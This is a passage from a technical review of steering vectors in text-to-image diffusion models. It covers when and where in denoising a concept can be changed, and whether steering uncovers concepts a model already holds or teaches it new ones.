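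Gaintseva and colleagues steer at every cross-attention layer, with a separate vector for each, so they need not choose a layer. To inspect these vectors, they run the model on the placeholder prompt "X" and replace each cross-attention layer's output with its steering vector, so the image receives no other information from text. Replacing the outputs of one layer or a small group at a time could show where a vector is enough to produce the concept, which is closer to what a user needs to know than where removing the vector does damage.

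For concepts that prompts can't produce, the search for the best block would have to start from pictures. Someone could optimise a separate vector at each of FLUX.1's 57 blocks, add each vector only at its own block, and score 100 pictures per block for each concept. Ten concepts would require 570 vectors and 57,000 pictures, which is manageable with a version of the model that needs only one denoising step. If the best blocks matched the ones that prompt-swapping identifies for similar concepts, users could choose a block from those results. Otherwise, they would have to repeat the search for each new concept.

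## At which denoising step can a concept still be changed?

In the best direct test, steering could move an object only in the early denoising steps, and it changed a picture's style most effectively around the middle. In the last steps, it changed little besides texture. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues added the same vector at every step in their shapes and face experiments, so those results can't show how the effect of steering differs between steps. The evidence on timing comes from larger models, and nearly all of it concerns concepts that prompts can already produce.

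### Moving objects and changing style

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. In their notation, time t falls from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on activations from t = 1, 0.5 and 0, so that each stage could have its own set of features. Each autoencoder describes an activation of 1,280 numbers using only 10 or 20 directions from a dictionary of 5,120.

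To label the directions, the researchers generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used detection programs to outline the objects in them. They labeled a direction "dog" if the area where it was active overlapped enough with the dogs in the finished pictures.

With these labels, they could predict where objects would end up. Activations from the first step gave rough positions, with an average overlap of about 0.26 between predicted and actual outlines (1 is a perfect match). At that step, the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. The predictions improved until about halfway through denoising and then levelled off.

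Tinaz and colleagues also steered at the bottleneck to test whether the layout can still change, which a prediction doesn't show. To confine an object to one quarter of the picture, they added the object's directions there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a direction such as "cartoon" at every position. They steered in one stage at a time: early (t from 1 to 0.6), middle (0.6 to 0.2) or final (0.2 to 0).

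| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style score rose | Visual change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

The object test used ten objects, and chance would give 25%. The style test used 1,000 prompts and three concepts: cartoon, painting, and sea and sand. The last column is LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, for the style test. (The paper's running text swaps the early and final success rates for style, and the values here follow its table.)

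Steering in the middle stage distorted pictures without moving the objects, even at a tenth of the strength used in the early stage. In one example, steering towards a book in the top left turned a tea cup there into a book but left the original large book where it was. So steering may still be able to add an object after it's too late to move one.

The result for style is weaker. Any rise in similarity to the style counted as a success, so random changes to a picture might succeed about half the time. The average rise was 0.021 in the middle stage and only 0.006 or 0.007 in the other two. The comparison also favours the middle stage, because Tinaz and colleagues chose the style directions for that stage by looking at example pictures, then matched them automatically to directions for the other stages. The final stage was also only half as long as the others.

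### Switching the prompt partway through

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, covered far more concepts by changing the prompt during denoising instead of the activations. Their method works as follows:

1. Start generating with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person".
2. At a chosen step, switch to a prompt that adds the concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person", and keep it until the end.
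3. Ask a vision-language model whether the finished picture shows the concept.
4. Repeat with 100 random seeds for each switching point, and record the share of pictures that show it.

A concept's reachability by prompting from a given step is the share of seeds that produce the concept when the prompt mentions it only from that step onwards. This share excludes seeds for which the base prompt already produces the concept.

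The switching point, τ, runs from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end, so a larger τ means an earlier switch. Two values summarise each curve. τ50 is the latest point at which switching still produces the concept in half the pictures, and τ70 is the latest point at which it still does in 70% of them.

For accessories such as glasses in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average τ70 is 0.62 and the average τ50 is 0.53. The model takes 50 steps, so these values correspond to switches after 19 steps and after 23 or 24 steps. A user who first mentions the accessory after 19 steps gets it in about 70% of pictures, but waiting another four or five steps reduces this to about 50%.

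| Model | τ70 for accessories | τ50 for accessories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

#### Which concepts must enter early

Sammani and colleagues tested about 800 descriptions, with each concept in eight scenes, on these three models as well as PixArt-α and FLUX.1-dev. Weather, season, time of day, style and colour had to be introduced early, and their success rates fell steeply once the switch came too late. Age and gender could be introduced as late as around the middle. Accessories could usually be introduced later than any other feature of a person. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, physical traits had a τ50 of 0.69, which allows only about 15 steps before the switch, compared with 23 or 24 for accessories.

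The curves don't seem to depend much on the choice of judge or prompt wording. Four vision-language models gave closely matching curves for animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and rewording the base prompt didn't change the general pattern.

A prompt switch has to come early to change the style, whereas Tinaz and colleagues changed style best by steering in the middle steps. Both results would make sense if a full change of style had to begin early and continue through the middle. A prompt that switches early stays in force through the middle steps, but Tinaz and colleagues stopped their early steering at t = 0.6. The two studies also measure style differently. Tinaz and colleagues' score rises with a slight shift towards a cartoon, while in the prompt-switching study a vision-language model has to recognise the whole picture as being in the requested style.

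#### Differences between model families

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified-flow models, which learn to move from noise to picture along a nearly straight path. Concepts generally became fixed earlier in these two models than in the other three, and success rates fell more sharply. PixArt-α is a transformer like FLUX.1, but it behaved more like the older U-Nets, so the change from U-Net to transformer can't fully explain the difference.

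Part of the difference may come from the noise schedule. τ gives the position in the run, and the amount of noise at that position depends on the schedule. Halfway through the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the multiplier on the noise is about 3.4 times the one on the picture. In a rectified flow with evenly spaced noise levels, the two multipliers are equal at that point. Comparing models at equal noise levels could therefore give a different ranking.

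#### Unusual combinations

A concept that was unusual for its scene had to be introduced earlier. In SDXL, medical scrubs had to be introduced earlier in a street than in a hospital, and a baby earlier at a bus stop than in a playground. The same was true of men as cashiers and women as football players, compared with more stereotypical combinations. Sammani and colleagues also compare a horse in a living room with a cat, but a horse is also much bigger than a cat. The scrubs and the baby are better evidence because only the scene changes.

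If the same pattern holds for steering, a vector meant to produce a rare combination, such as a yellow strawberry, has to act from near the start of denoising, even if the same concept could be added later in a more familiar picture. Sammani and colleagues didn't check how often the combinations occur in the training data, so calling them "unusual" is a common-sense judgment.

Most pairs of concepts had nearly the same deadlines together as separately. An exception was "female" and "sketch" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which could both be added later when the prompt introduced them together. So the deadline for a combination of concepts can't always be inferred from their individual deadlines.

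#### Removing a concept again

Sammani and colleagues also tested removal by starting with the concept in the prompt and dropping it partway through. Removal generally stopped working much earlier than insertion. A few early steps with "old" in the prompt can therefore be enough to produce an old person, while a user who starts without the word can still add it considerably later. The researchers treat this result as secondary because the removal curves were less consistent across concepts and models.

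### The cost of changing a picture early

An earlier change is more likely to work, but it alters more of the rest of the picture. Sammani and colleagues measured this by editing 1,760 generated pictures, from 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each. They chose the switching point from the average curve for each type of concept, so a switch at τ90 comes earlier than one at τ50.

| Method | Similarity to the original picture | Match with the new prompt | Directional CLIP |
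|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at τ30 | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at τ50 | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at τ70 | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch at τ90 | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |

Moving the switch from τ50 to τ90 raises directional CLIP from 0.139 to 0.196 and lowers similarity to the original from 0.889 to 0.768. Sammani and colleagues recommend switching between τ50 and τ70 and report that this outperforms both existing editing methods in the last two rows. At τ50 it does so on all three measures, but at τ70 NTI+P2P preserves the original better.

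The trade-off matters less for reaching a concept than for editing an image. Someone who wants a red triangle behind a green square has no original picture to preserve, so they can steer from the first step. The trade-off matters again if the prompt already produces most of the target, because strong early steering could spoil the parts that were right.

### Steering at only some of the steps

These deadlines apply to prompts, and applying them to steering vectors is an inference. A vector can have a stronger effect than a prompt, so it might still work after the prompt's deadline. Prompt-switching also can't measure a deadline for a concept that prompts never produce, because the curve stays near zero at every step.

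#### Evidence for the early steps

Meral, Oktay and colleagues tested this in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026), using vectors in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They fitted the vectors to imitate models that other researchers had trained further with rewards for either drawing requested words legibly or making pictures people are likely to prefer. They used one set of vectors for the first 20 denoising steps and another for the last 20, then tried each set alone.

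| Steps with steering | Gain in the score for legible words | Gain in the preference score |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.325 | 1.416 |
| First 20 | 0.309 (95%) | 1.155 (82%) |
| Last 20 | 0.044 (14%) | 0.244 (17%) |

Steering in the first 20 steps produced nearly all the gain in legible words, even though those steps cover only the noisiest part of the process, where the noise is weighted at least three times as heavily as the picture. These scores are rewards, not the share of pictures that contain a concept, but the score for words is fairly close to such a share because it measures whether the requested text appears.

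*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) similarly found that steering a video model helped most during the early, noisy steps. That study changed a few unusually large activations to improve overall quality, so it is only indirect evidence about individual concepts.

#### Evidence for later steps

A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, gave the opposite result. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026), steering towards a class for all 100 steps produced the right class in 94.3% of pictures. Steering for only the last 50 steps gave 90.2%, while steering for only the first 50 gave 24.2%, not far above the 10% expected from chance. Steering for only the last 20 steps still gave 60.8%.

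This may be partly because the researchers found the direction at a single noise level near the end of denoising, so it probably suited the later activations better than the early ones. A direction found at a high noise level might have given the first half a better score.

Steering can also work when it starts at an intermediate denoising step. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied choices that a prompt leaves open, such as the gender of the person in "a photo of a person". They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, labelled them with a classifier, and trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict each label from the activations at each step. They then used the probes' weights as steering vectors.

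Zaleska and colleagues started steering after step 15 because their probes were less accurate before then. By that point the model had begun settling on a gender, but steering still reduced their measure of gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087. Steering can therefore still change a choice that is already readable from the activations. In their example pictures, starting later preserved more of the original structure and still changed the person's apparent age, but they don't report success rates for different starting points.

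Wu and Summa also suppress steering in the early steps, because they want to change a picture's style without changing its content. The best time to start steering depends on what the user wants to keep.

#### One vector or several

Several tests suggest that the same vectors can work at every denoising step, even if different concepts form at different steps. *SHIFT* computes its vectors for FLUX.1 at the first step and reuses them at all the others, which worked about as well as computing new vectors for each step. Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell, which takes 4 steps, also worked in FLUX.1-dev, which takes 28. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Meral and colleagues found that using one set of vectors throughout gave a preference gain of 1.46, compared with 1.47 for separate early and late sets.

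*Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) attributes this stability to rectified flow, whose straight path should let the same vector suit every step. A straight path may help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which isn't a rectified-flow model, Zaleska and colleagues reduced gender imbalance about as well with a single vector derived from five steps. Haas and colleagues could also reuse directions across steps in their face model, which wasn't a rectified-flow model either.

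In the test by Meral and colleagues, a single set of vectors was enough for every step, but most of the gain came from the first half of denoising.

### Why a picture can commit suddenly

A small example shows how a gradual process can suddenly fix an outcome. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) consider "pictures" made of a single number. Half the training pictures are −1 and half are +1, which could stand for winter and summer.

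Add noise of variance v to one of these numbers and call the result x. The best estimate of the original is then

x̂_0 = tanh(x/v)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If x is 0.5 and v is 4, the estimate is 0.12, which is close to the average of winter and summer. If x is still 0.5 but v has fallen to 0.25, the estimate is 0.96, so the picture is almost certainly summer.

Denoising pulls x towards this estimate. A value m is a resting point if the estimate for m is m itself:

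m = tanh(m/v)

When v is above 1, the only solution is 0, so every picture is pulled towards the point midway between the two outcomes. When v falls below 1, that point becomes unstable and two new resting points appear, at about −0.53 and 0.53 when v is 0.9, and very close to −1 and 1 when v is 0.25. A small random difference around v = 1 determines which one the picture moves towards, and after that the picture is "trapped", as Raya and Ambrogioni put it. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) points out that the same equation describes a simple model of a magnet.

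#### Too early and too late

The example also shows what happens if someone pushes x towards summer just once. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, the probability that the picture ends at +1 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/v))

The table shows the effect of adding 0.5 to x at three noise levels. The starting value is −0.25 where the picture's season is not yet determined, and −1 where it is already fixed as winter.

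| Noise variance v | x before and after the push | Chance of summer before | Chance of summer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.04 | −1 to −0.5 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The push makes a real difference only near the transition. At v = 25, later noise removes most of it, and at v = 0.04 it is too small to overcome the commitment. A vector applied at every step avoids the risk of acting too early because it still acts at the transition. Switching the prompt has the same advantage, which may be why the success rates in Sammani and colleagues' experiments never fell when the switch came earlier.

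#### Large differences settle first

If the two training values are −c and c instead, the transition happens at v = c². Doubling the distance between the values therefore quadruples the noise variance at the transition, which places it earlier in denoising. In a real picture, the distance depends on how many numbers a concept changes and by how much. If changing the season alters 10,000 numbers and adding glasses alters 100, all by the same amount, the squared distance is 100 times as large for the season. The season should therefore be decided at 100 times the noise variance at which the glasses are.

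This fits the prompt-switching results, where weather and season had to be introduced earlier than age, and age earlier than accessories. It may also help explain the CIFAR-10 result. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so two classes differ in far fewer values than they would in a large photograph, and the class could still be changeable at a later step.

The average curves for real models fall more gradually than the example suggests, perhaps because concepts are settled at different steps for different seeds and scenes. Real concepts also overlap and vary, and a trained network only approximates the best estimate. The theory can suggest which of two concepts will be settled first in a picture, but not the last step at which a particular vector still works in FLUX.1. Finding that step would require starting the same vector at different steps and counting the pictures that show the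 concept.

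## Does steering uncover a concept or teach it?

Steering can uncover a concept the model already has or teach it a new one, and the best guide to which has happened is the source of the steering vector. If the vector came from the model's own encoding of an instruction, it used no new pictures, so the model must already have been able to draw the target. If it came from pictures of the target, as in the shapes experiments, it may also carry information that the model lacked.

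Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues lean towards the view that steering uncovers a concept. They suggest that a model's representations of words and pictures can be misaligned, so that the prompt fails to retrieve visual information the model has. The opposite view is that the optimisation stores information from the target pictures in the vector, and the frozen network turns it back into a picture. A company can give users better controls for concepts its model already holds, but a concept that has to be taught requires pictures each time.

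### Abilities that appear before prompts can use them

The best evidence for uncovering comes from the small models of Park and colleagues, which learn from three of four combinations and must draw the fourth. In this version, the training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles, and the target was a small blue circle. Park and colleagues saved copies of each model during training and tested every copy with an ordinary request, with over-prompting (an exaggerated request) and with an intervention on the encoded request h:

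h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

They computed h_blue by encoding an extreme blue and projecting h onto that direction, and computed h_large similarly from a large size. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the intervention doubles the "blue" part of the request and halves the "large" part. This is close to steering in prompt space, except that the directions come from the model's encoding of instructions instead of from pictures.

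Both the intervention and over-prompting produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary prompts did so from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never in others.

Nobody showed these models a small blue circle, so it's hard to see how the intervention could have taught them to draw one. Park and colleagues tried four values of α and four of β, but choosing the best of 16 settings supplies at most four bits of information (log₂ 16). None of the methods worked on copies of the models saved before the transition, so the intervention can't produce the circle unless the network has already learned something.

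The same gap appeared with celebrity faces. Park and colleagues trained a model on pictures of men with and without hats and women without hats, then asked for women with hats. Prompting still failed after 2 million training steps, mostly producing pictures that resembled women without hats. With the intervention, accuracy began to rise at about 500,000 steps. A model may therefore be able to draw a combination long before a prompt can produce it, and further training doesn't always close the gap.

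These experiments cover only unseen combinations. The models had already drawn blue circles and small circles, and only had to combine the two properties. The experiments can't show that a model can draw a square in front when it has seen squares only at the back.

#### Swapping the part that reads the request

Park and colleagues also tried to find out what the models were still learning after 6,000 steps. Their network has a small module that encodes the request and a U-Net that draws the picture. They put the module from the end of training into copies of the network saved earlier. If an early U-Net could then draw small blue circles from an ordinary request, it already had the ability and had lacked only the right encoding of the request.

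In some of the five runs, but not all, the swap worked at about the same point in training as the other interventions. The replacement module had trained for longer, but on the same three combinations, so it couldn't have introduced the target. This makes the successes good evidence that the swap uncovered the concept rather than taught it. The failures are harder to interpret, because a module and a U-Net that have adapted to each other may not work with earlier or later versions of each other. In runs where prompting never succeeded, there was also no working module to swap in.

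#### Competence and performance

Park and colleagues describe the gap using cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. A bilingual person speaking English is still competent in their other language, though a listener would have no evidence of it. Similarly, a model that draws small blue circles only after an intervention is competent but performs badly when prompted.

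It is hard to decide which interventions should count as evidence that a model already has a capability. Park and colleagues' definition of a capability doesn't restrict how someone elicits it. But if the intervention supplies most of the picture, success is weak evidence of the model's competence. A computer screen can display any picture if it receives the right signal, and nobody would say that the screen knows how to draw. The four bits in Park and colleagues' intervention are clearly too few to describe a picture, but a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers might hold enough information to do so.

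### How much a fitted vector could carry

The steering vectors for the shapes have 5,120 or 8,192 adjustable numbers, while a whole picture has 12,288. Picking out one of the 54 combinations takes less than six bits, so either vector has plenty of room for information about what a square in front looks like.

Textual Inversion shows that this kind of fitting can introduce something new. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) take three to five pictures of an object, such as a particular mug, and invent a placeholder word for it. They then optimise that word's vector for 5,000 steps, using the same noise-estimation loss that trained the model, which stays frozen. Prompts containing the new word produce pictures resembling the mug. The main difference from steering in prompt space is that the new vector enters before the text encoder and stands for a single word,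 while v_p is added after the encoder and has separate numbers for every token.

A training set is unlikely to have included one user's mug, so the new vector must carry the information that distinguishes that mug from others. This information is hard to put into words. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, in up to 12 or up to 30 words, and the learned word produced closer likenesses than the descriptions did.

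But the model also contributes a great deal. It can fill a learned bowl with food or put a learned object on a beach, although the example pictures show neither. It also tends to capture an object's general character rather than its precise shape. The vector seems to select and adjust things the model can already draw, rather than teach it to draw them from scratch.

Gal and colleagues also found a trade-off that might help to distinguish uncovering a concept from teaching it. Vectors closer to those of real words responded better to the rest of the prompt, which made them easier to use in new scenes, but they captured the object in less detail. If a steering vector for a square in front still worked when the user changed the back shape or the colours, it would be behaving more like a word the model was trained on, whereas a vector that kept reproducing the target pictures would probably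 be carrying their content.

#### Shapes in unseen positions

The strongest evidence in the shapes experiments that steering teaches a concept is that it often produced a square in front. The target pictures were the only inputs that showed one there.

Steering could still have uncovered an existing ability here. The training pictures included thousands of partly hidden squares, and the model had learned to draw circles and triangles in front. It may already have been able to combine the two, with the vector only selecting the combination. Both accounts predict success, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. An intervention like Park and colleagues' could do so by taking the direction for "square" from captions about squares at the back and applying it to the words for the front shape. Success without any target pictures would be good evidence that the model already had the ability.

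### Why captions limit both explanations

Steering failed on concepts missing from the captions, even though the target pictures showed them. This is some evidence against the view that steering teaches concepts, because a vector that could teach any concept should have succeeded regardless of what the captions omitted.

This rules out the extreme view that a fitted vector can make the network draw any picture, but it doesn't rule out teaching in other cases. If text never gained control over the back colour, a vector in prompt space had no way to pass on what the target pictures showed. Text did control the front shape, so a vector could have used that control to teach the model about squares in front.

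The failures are equally hard to explain if steering uncovers a concept the model already has. A model trained without the back colour in its captions often draws red shapes at the back, but not on request. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues similarly note that Stable Diffusion sometimes draws people facing left, so it seems to have some understanding of direction. These models plainly have the concept, yet steering couldn't produce it reliably.

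Even when a model holds a concept and pictures of it are available, steering works only if the vector enters at a place that has some control over the concept. This conclusion depends on the search having been good enough, and the short runs on faces and on Stable Diffusion may not have been. The reply from missing captions is therefore moderately strong for the shapes, where the search ran much longer, and weak for faces and Stable Diffusion.

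### Other ways to reach rare concepts

If steering can produce a rare concept without any pictures of it, the model probably already represented that concept. Several methods work without pictures, and others need a few.

#### Choosing the starting noise

*Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* examines whether Stable Diffusion retains rare concepts or loses them to common ones. For the rarest quarter of 1,000 object classes, a classifier recognised the right object in about half the pictures, so the model had kept many of these concepts. The paper's explanation for the failures is that training on a common concept covers a large part of the space of possible noise, while training on a rare one covers only a small part. When a prompt names a rare concept, most random noise therefore falls outside the part covered in training.

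The paper's method, SeedSelect, finds suitable noise by generating a picture, comparing it with three to five reference pictures, and adjusting the noise to bring the generated picture closer to the references in overall meaning (measured with CLIP) and appearance. Human judges chose between its pictures and those of a model fine-tuned on real examples. For rare classes, they preferred SeedSelect 69% of the time, the fine-tuned model 16% of the time, and neither the rest of the time.

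The search leaves the weights and activations unedited, but it could still put information about the target into the starting noise. For a 512-by-512 picture in Stable Diffusion, that noise has 16,384 numbers, more than either steering vector in the shapes model, and the search fits them to reference pictures. The ordinary pictures that came out right are cleaner evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because random noise contains no information about the concept. If half of them are right, picking a good one adds only one bit of information.

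SeedSelect gives poor pictures of concepts that have only a few examples in the training data, even though it can adjust so many numbers. This suggests that it depends heavily on what the model has learned.

#### Changing the prompt during generation

*Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find a common concept related to a rare one, such as "furry dog" for "furry frog". The image model alternates between the two prompts during the early denoising steps, then continues with the original. The language model also rates how much visual detail the rare concept needs, from 1 to 5. The alternation ends after 10% of the steps for the lowest rating and 80% for the highest.

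A simplified calculation shows why a dog can help with a frog. Suppose a picture has just two numbers, one for furriness and one for the kind of animal, and real pictures of furry frogs have an average of (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in each. The model has the right average for furry frogs but is very uncertain about the fur, with a standard deviation of 20. It knows furry dogs well, with an average of (0, 10) and a standard deviation of 1. If the sampler gives the frog prompt a weight of 0.8 and the dog prompt 0.2, the standard deviation for fur becomes

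1/√(0.8/20² + 0.2/1²) ≈ 2.2

The average for the animal moves from 0 to 2, slightly towards a dog. The distance from the true distribution, measured by a standard formula that combines errors in the average and the spread, falls from 19 to about 2.3. The model applies what it learned about fur from dogs to the frog, which also becomes slightly dog-like. Returning to the original prompt should remove some of that dog-likeness.

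*Rare-to-Frequent* reports successes on concepts that models almost always failed to draw even with careful rewording. Only text enters the image model, so these successes are strong evidence that the model already had the parts and could combine them. They also show that testing one fixed prompt at a time underestimates what prompts can do. *ADAPT* (2026) points out that the results can vary with the language model's answers, and uses attention scores to reduce the variation.

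*DCR* (2026) does the opposite and pushes the picture away from the common alternative. For "a snowy beach", it relaxes the rare part of the prompt to see what the model draws by default, then removes the part of the guidance that leads there. This improved rare combinations without example pictures, which suggests that a model can default to a common picture even when it is able to draw the rare one.

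#### Spreading out the words

*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that steering uncovers concepts in larger models rather than teaching them. Its method, ToRA, steers activations without a fitted vector. Before each block that processes text and image together, ToRA finds the main directions in which the prompt's tokens differ and stretches them by a factor of 1.3, moving the tokens further apart. It then rotates the remaining directions towards the difference between the prompt's encoding and that of an empty prompt, because stretching alone sometimes weakened the prompt's meaning.

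The same rule applies to every prompt, so it can't contain information about any particular concept. The table gives scores from the language model GPT-4o for how well pictures matched rare prompts.

| Model and type of prompt | Ordinary prompting | Rare-to-Frequent | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, unusual property of one object | 49.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, relation between objects | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
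| Stable Diffusion 3, complex prompt with several objects | 70.0 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, unusual property of one object | 72.3 | 78.7 | 77.5 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, relation between objects | 62.5 | 54.5 | 67.3 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, complex prompt with several objects | 78.1 | 66.8 | 72.3 |

Stable Diffusion 3 could evidently draw many objects with unusual properties that ordinary prompts didn't bring out. The gains were much smaller for relations, and both methods worsened FLUX.1-schnell's results on complex prompts, although Kang and colleagues report improvements in every category. ToRA also helped with common prompts, raising Stable Diffusion 3's GenEval score for giving each object the right attributes from 0.36 to 0.61. Some of what looks like missing knowledge of rare concepts may therefore be a general weakness in following prompts.

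RareBench, the set of prompts behind the table, mostly combines familiar things in unfamiliar ways, as in "a tiger striped golden retriever". So ToRA's success on it doesn't show that a model has a representation of an object that rarely appeared in its training data.

#### Updating the weights

Successful fine-tuning is the weakest evidence that a model already knew a concept, because weights can store new information. The number of pictures it needed is better evidence. Verma and colleagues needed about 250 for an unfamiliar concept, which suggests that fine-tuning taught it to the model. If a model needed only five pictures to draw a class of objects well, it would probably have had most of the knowledge already.

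The methods also differ in what they cost the user:

| Method | Example pictures | Time or search |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' intervention | None | 16 combinations of strengths |
| ToRA | None | No search for each concept |
| Rare-to-Frequent | None | A language model's answer for each prompt |
| SeedSelect | 3 to 5 (up to 50 in the tests) | 1 to 5 minutes per concept |
| Textual Inversion | 3 to 5 | About two hours originally, 30 to 60 minutes on a faster graphics card |
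| DreamBooth, a form of fine-tuning | A few | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Fitted steering vector | 100 for faces, 200 for Stable Diffusion | 11 to 13 optimisation steps |

Fitting steering vectors took by far the most pictures, although fewer may have been enough. For an unusual property of a familiar object, it makes sense to start with the methods that need no pictures.

### Experiments that would separate the two explanations

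The most obvious control is to train a shapes model on pictures with no squares in any position, then fit a vector to pictures with a square in front. If steering then failed, its earlier success must have depended on the squares at the back. If it worked as often as before, the vector would be supplying the square. However, a model trained on triangles can already produce straight edges and corners, and might assemble a square from them. The experiment should therefore include concepts at different distances from the training data, such as a square, a star and a handwritten letter.

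A cleaner test could use the models Park and colleagues saved during training, fitting a vector to pictures of small blue circles at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps. Their own interventions worked only from about 6,000 steps. If a fitted vector worked at 2,000, it would be adding something the network lacked. If it also worked only from 6,000, that would support uncovering, because a vector with many adjustable numbers would have worked no earlier in training than a direction taken from the request.

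A third experiment would test how much a vector can add to the shapes model by fitting one to celebrity photographs. If the steered model drew recognisable faces, success with squares would be weak evidence that it had already learned squares. Failure to draw faces would show that the frozen network limits what a vector can add.

Limiting the information that goes into the vector would also help. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure for language models that could guide this. It distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching one by estimating, in bits, how much useful information training adds to the weights. Eliciting a latent ability may take very little data. For steering, researchers could fit vectors to 1, 5, 25 and 100 pictures, or allow only mixtures of the differences between a few known words. If a vector fitted with five pictures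 and nine adjustable numbers worked as well as one fitted with 100 pictures and 5,120 numbers, it could have taught the model little.

When a model occasionally draws a concept, as Stable Diffusion does with beakers, a steering vector could be fitted only to the model's own successful pictures. The only outside information would then be someone's choice of which outputs to keep. Comparing this vector with one fitted only to outside photographs would show how much the photographs add. The same comparison would be possible for people walking left, but not for a square in front if the model never draws one by chance.
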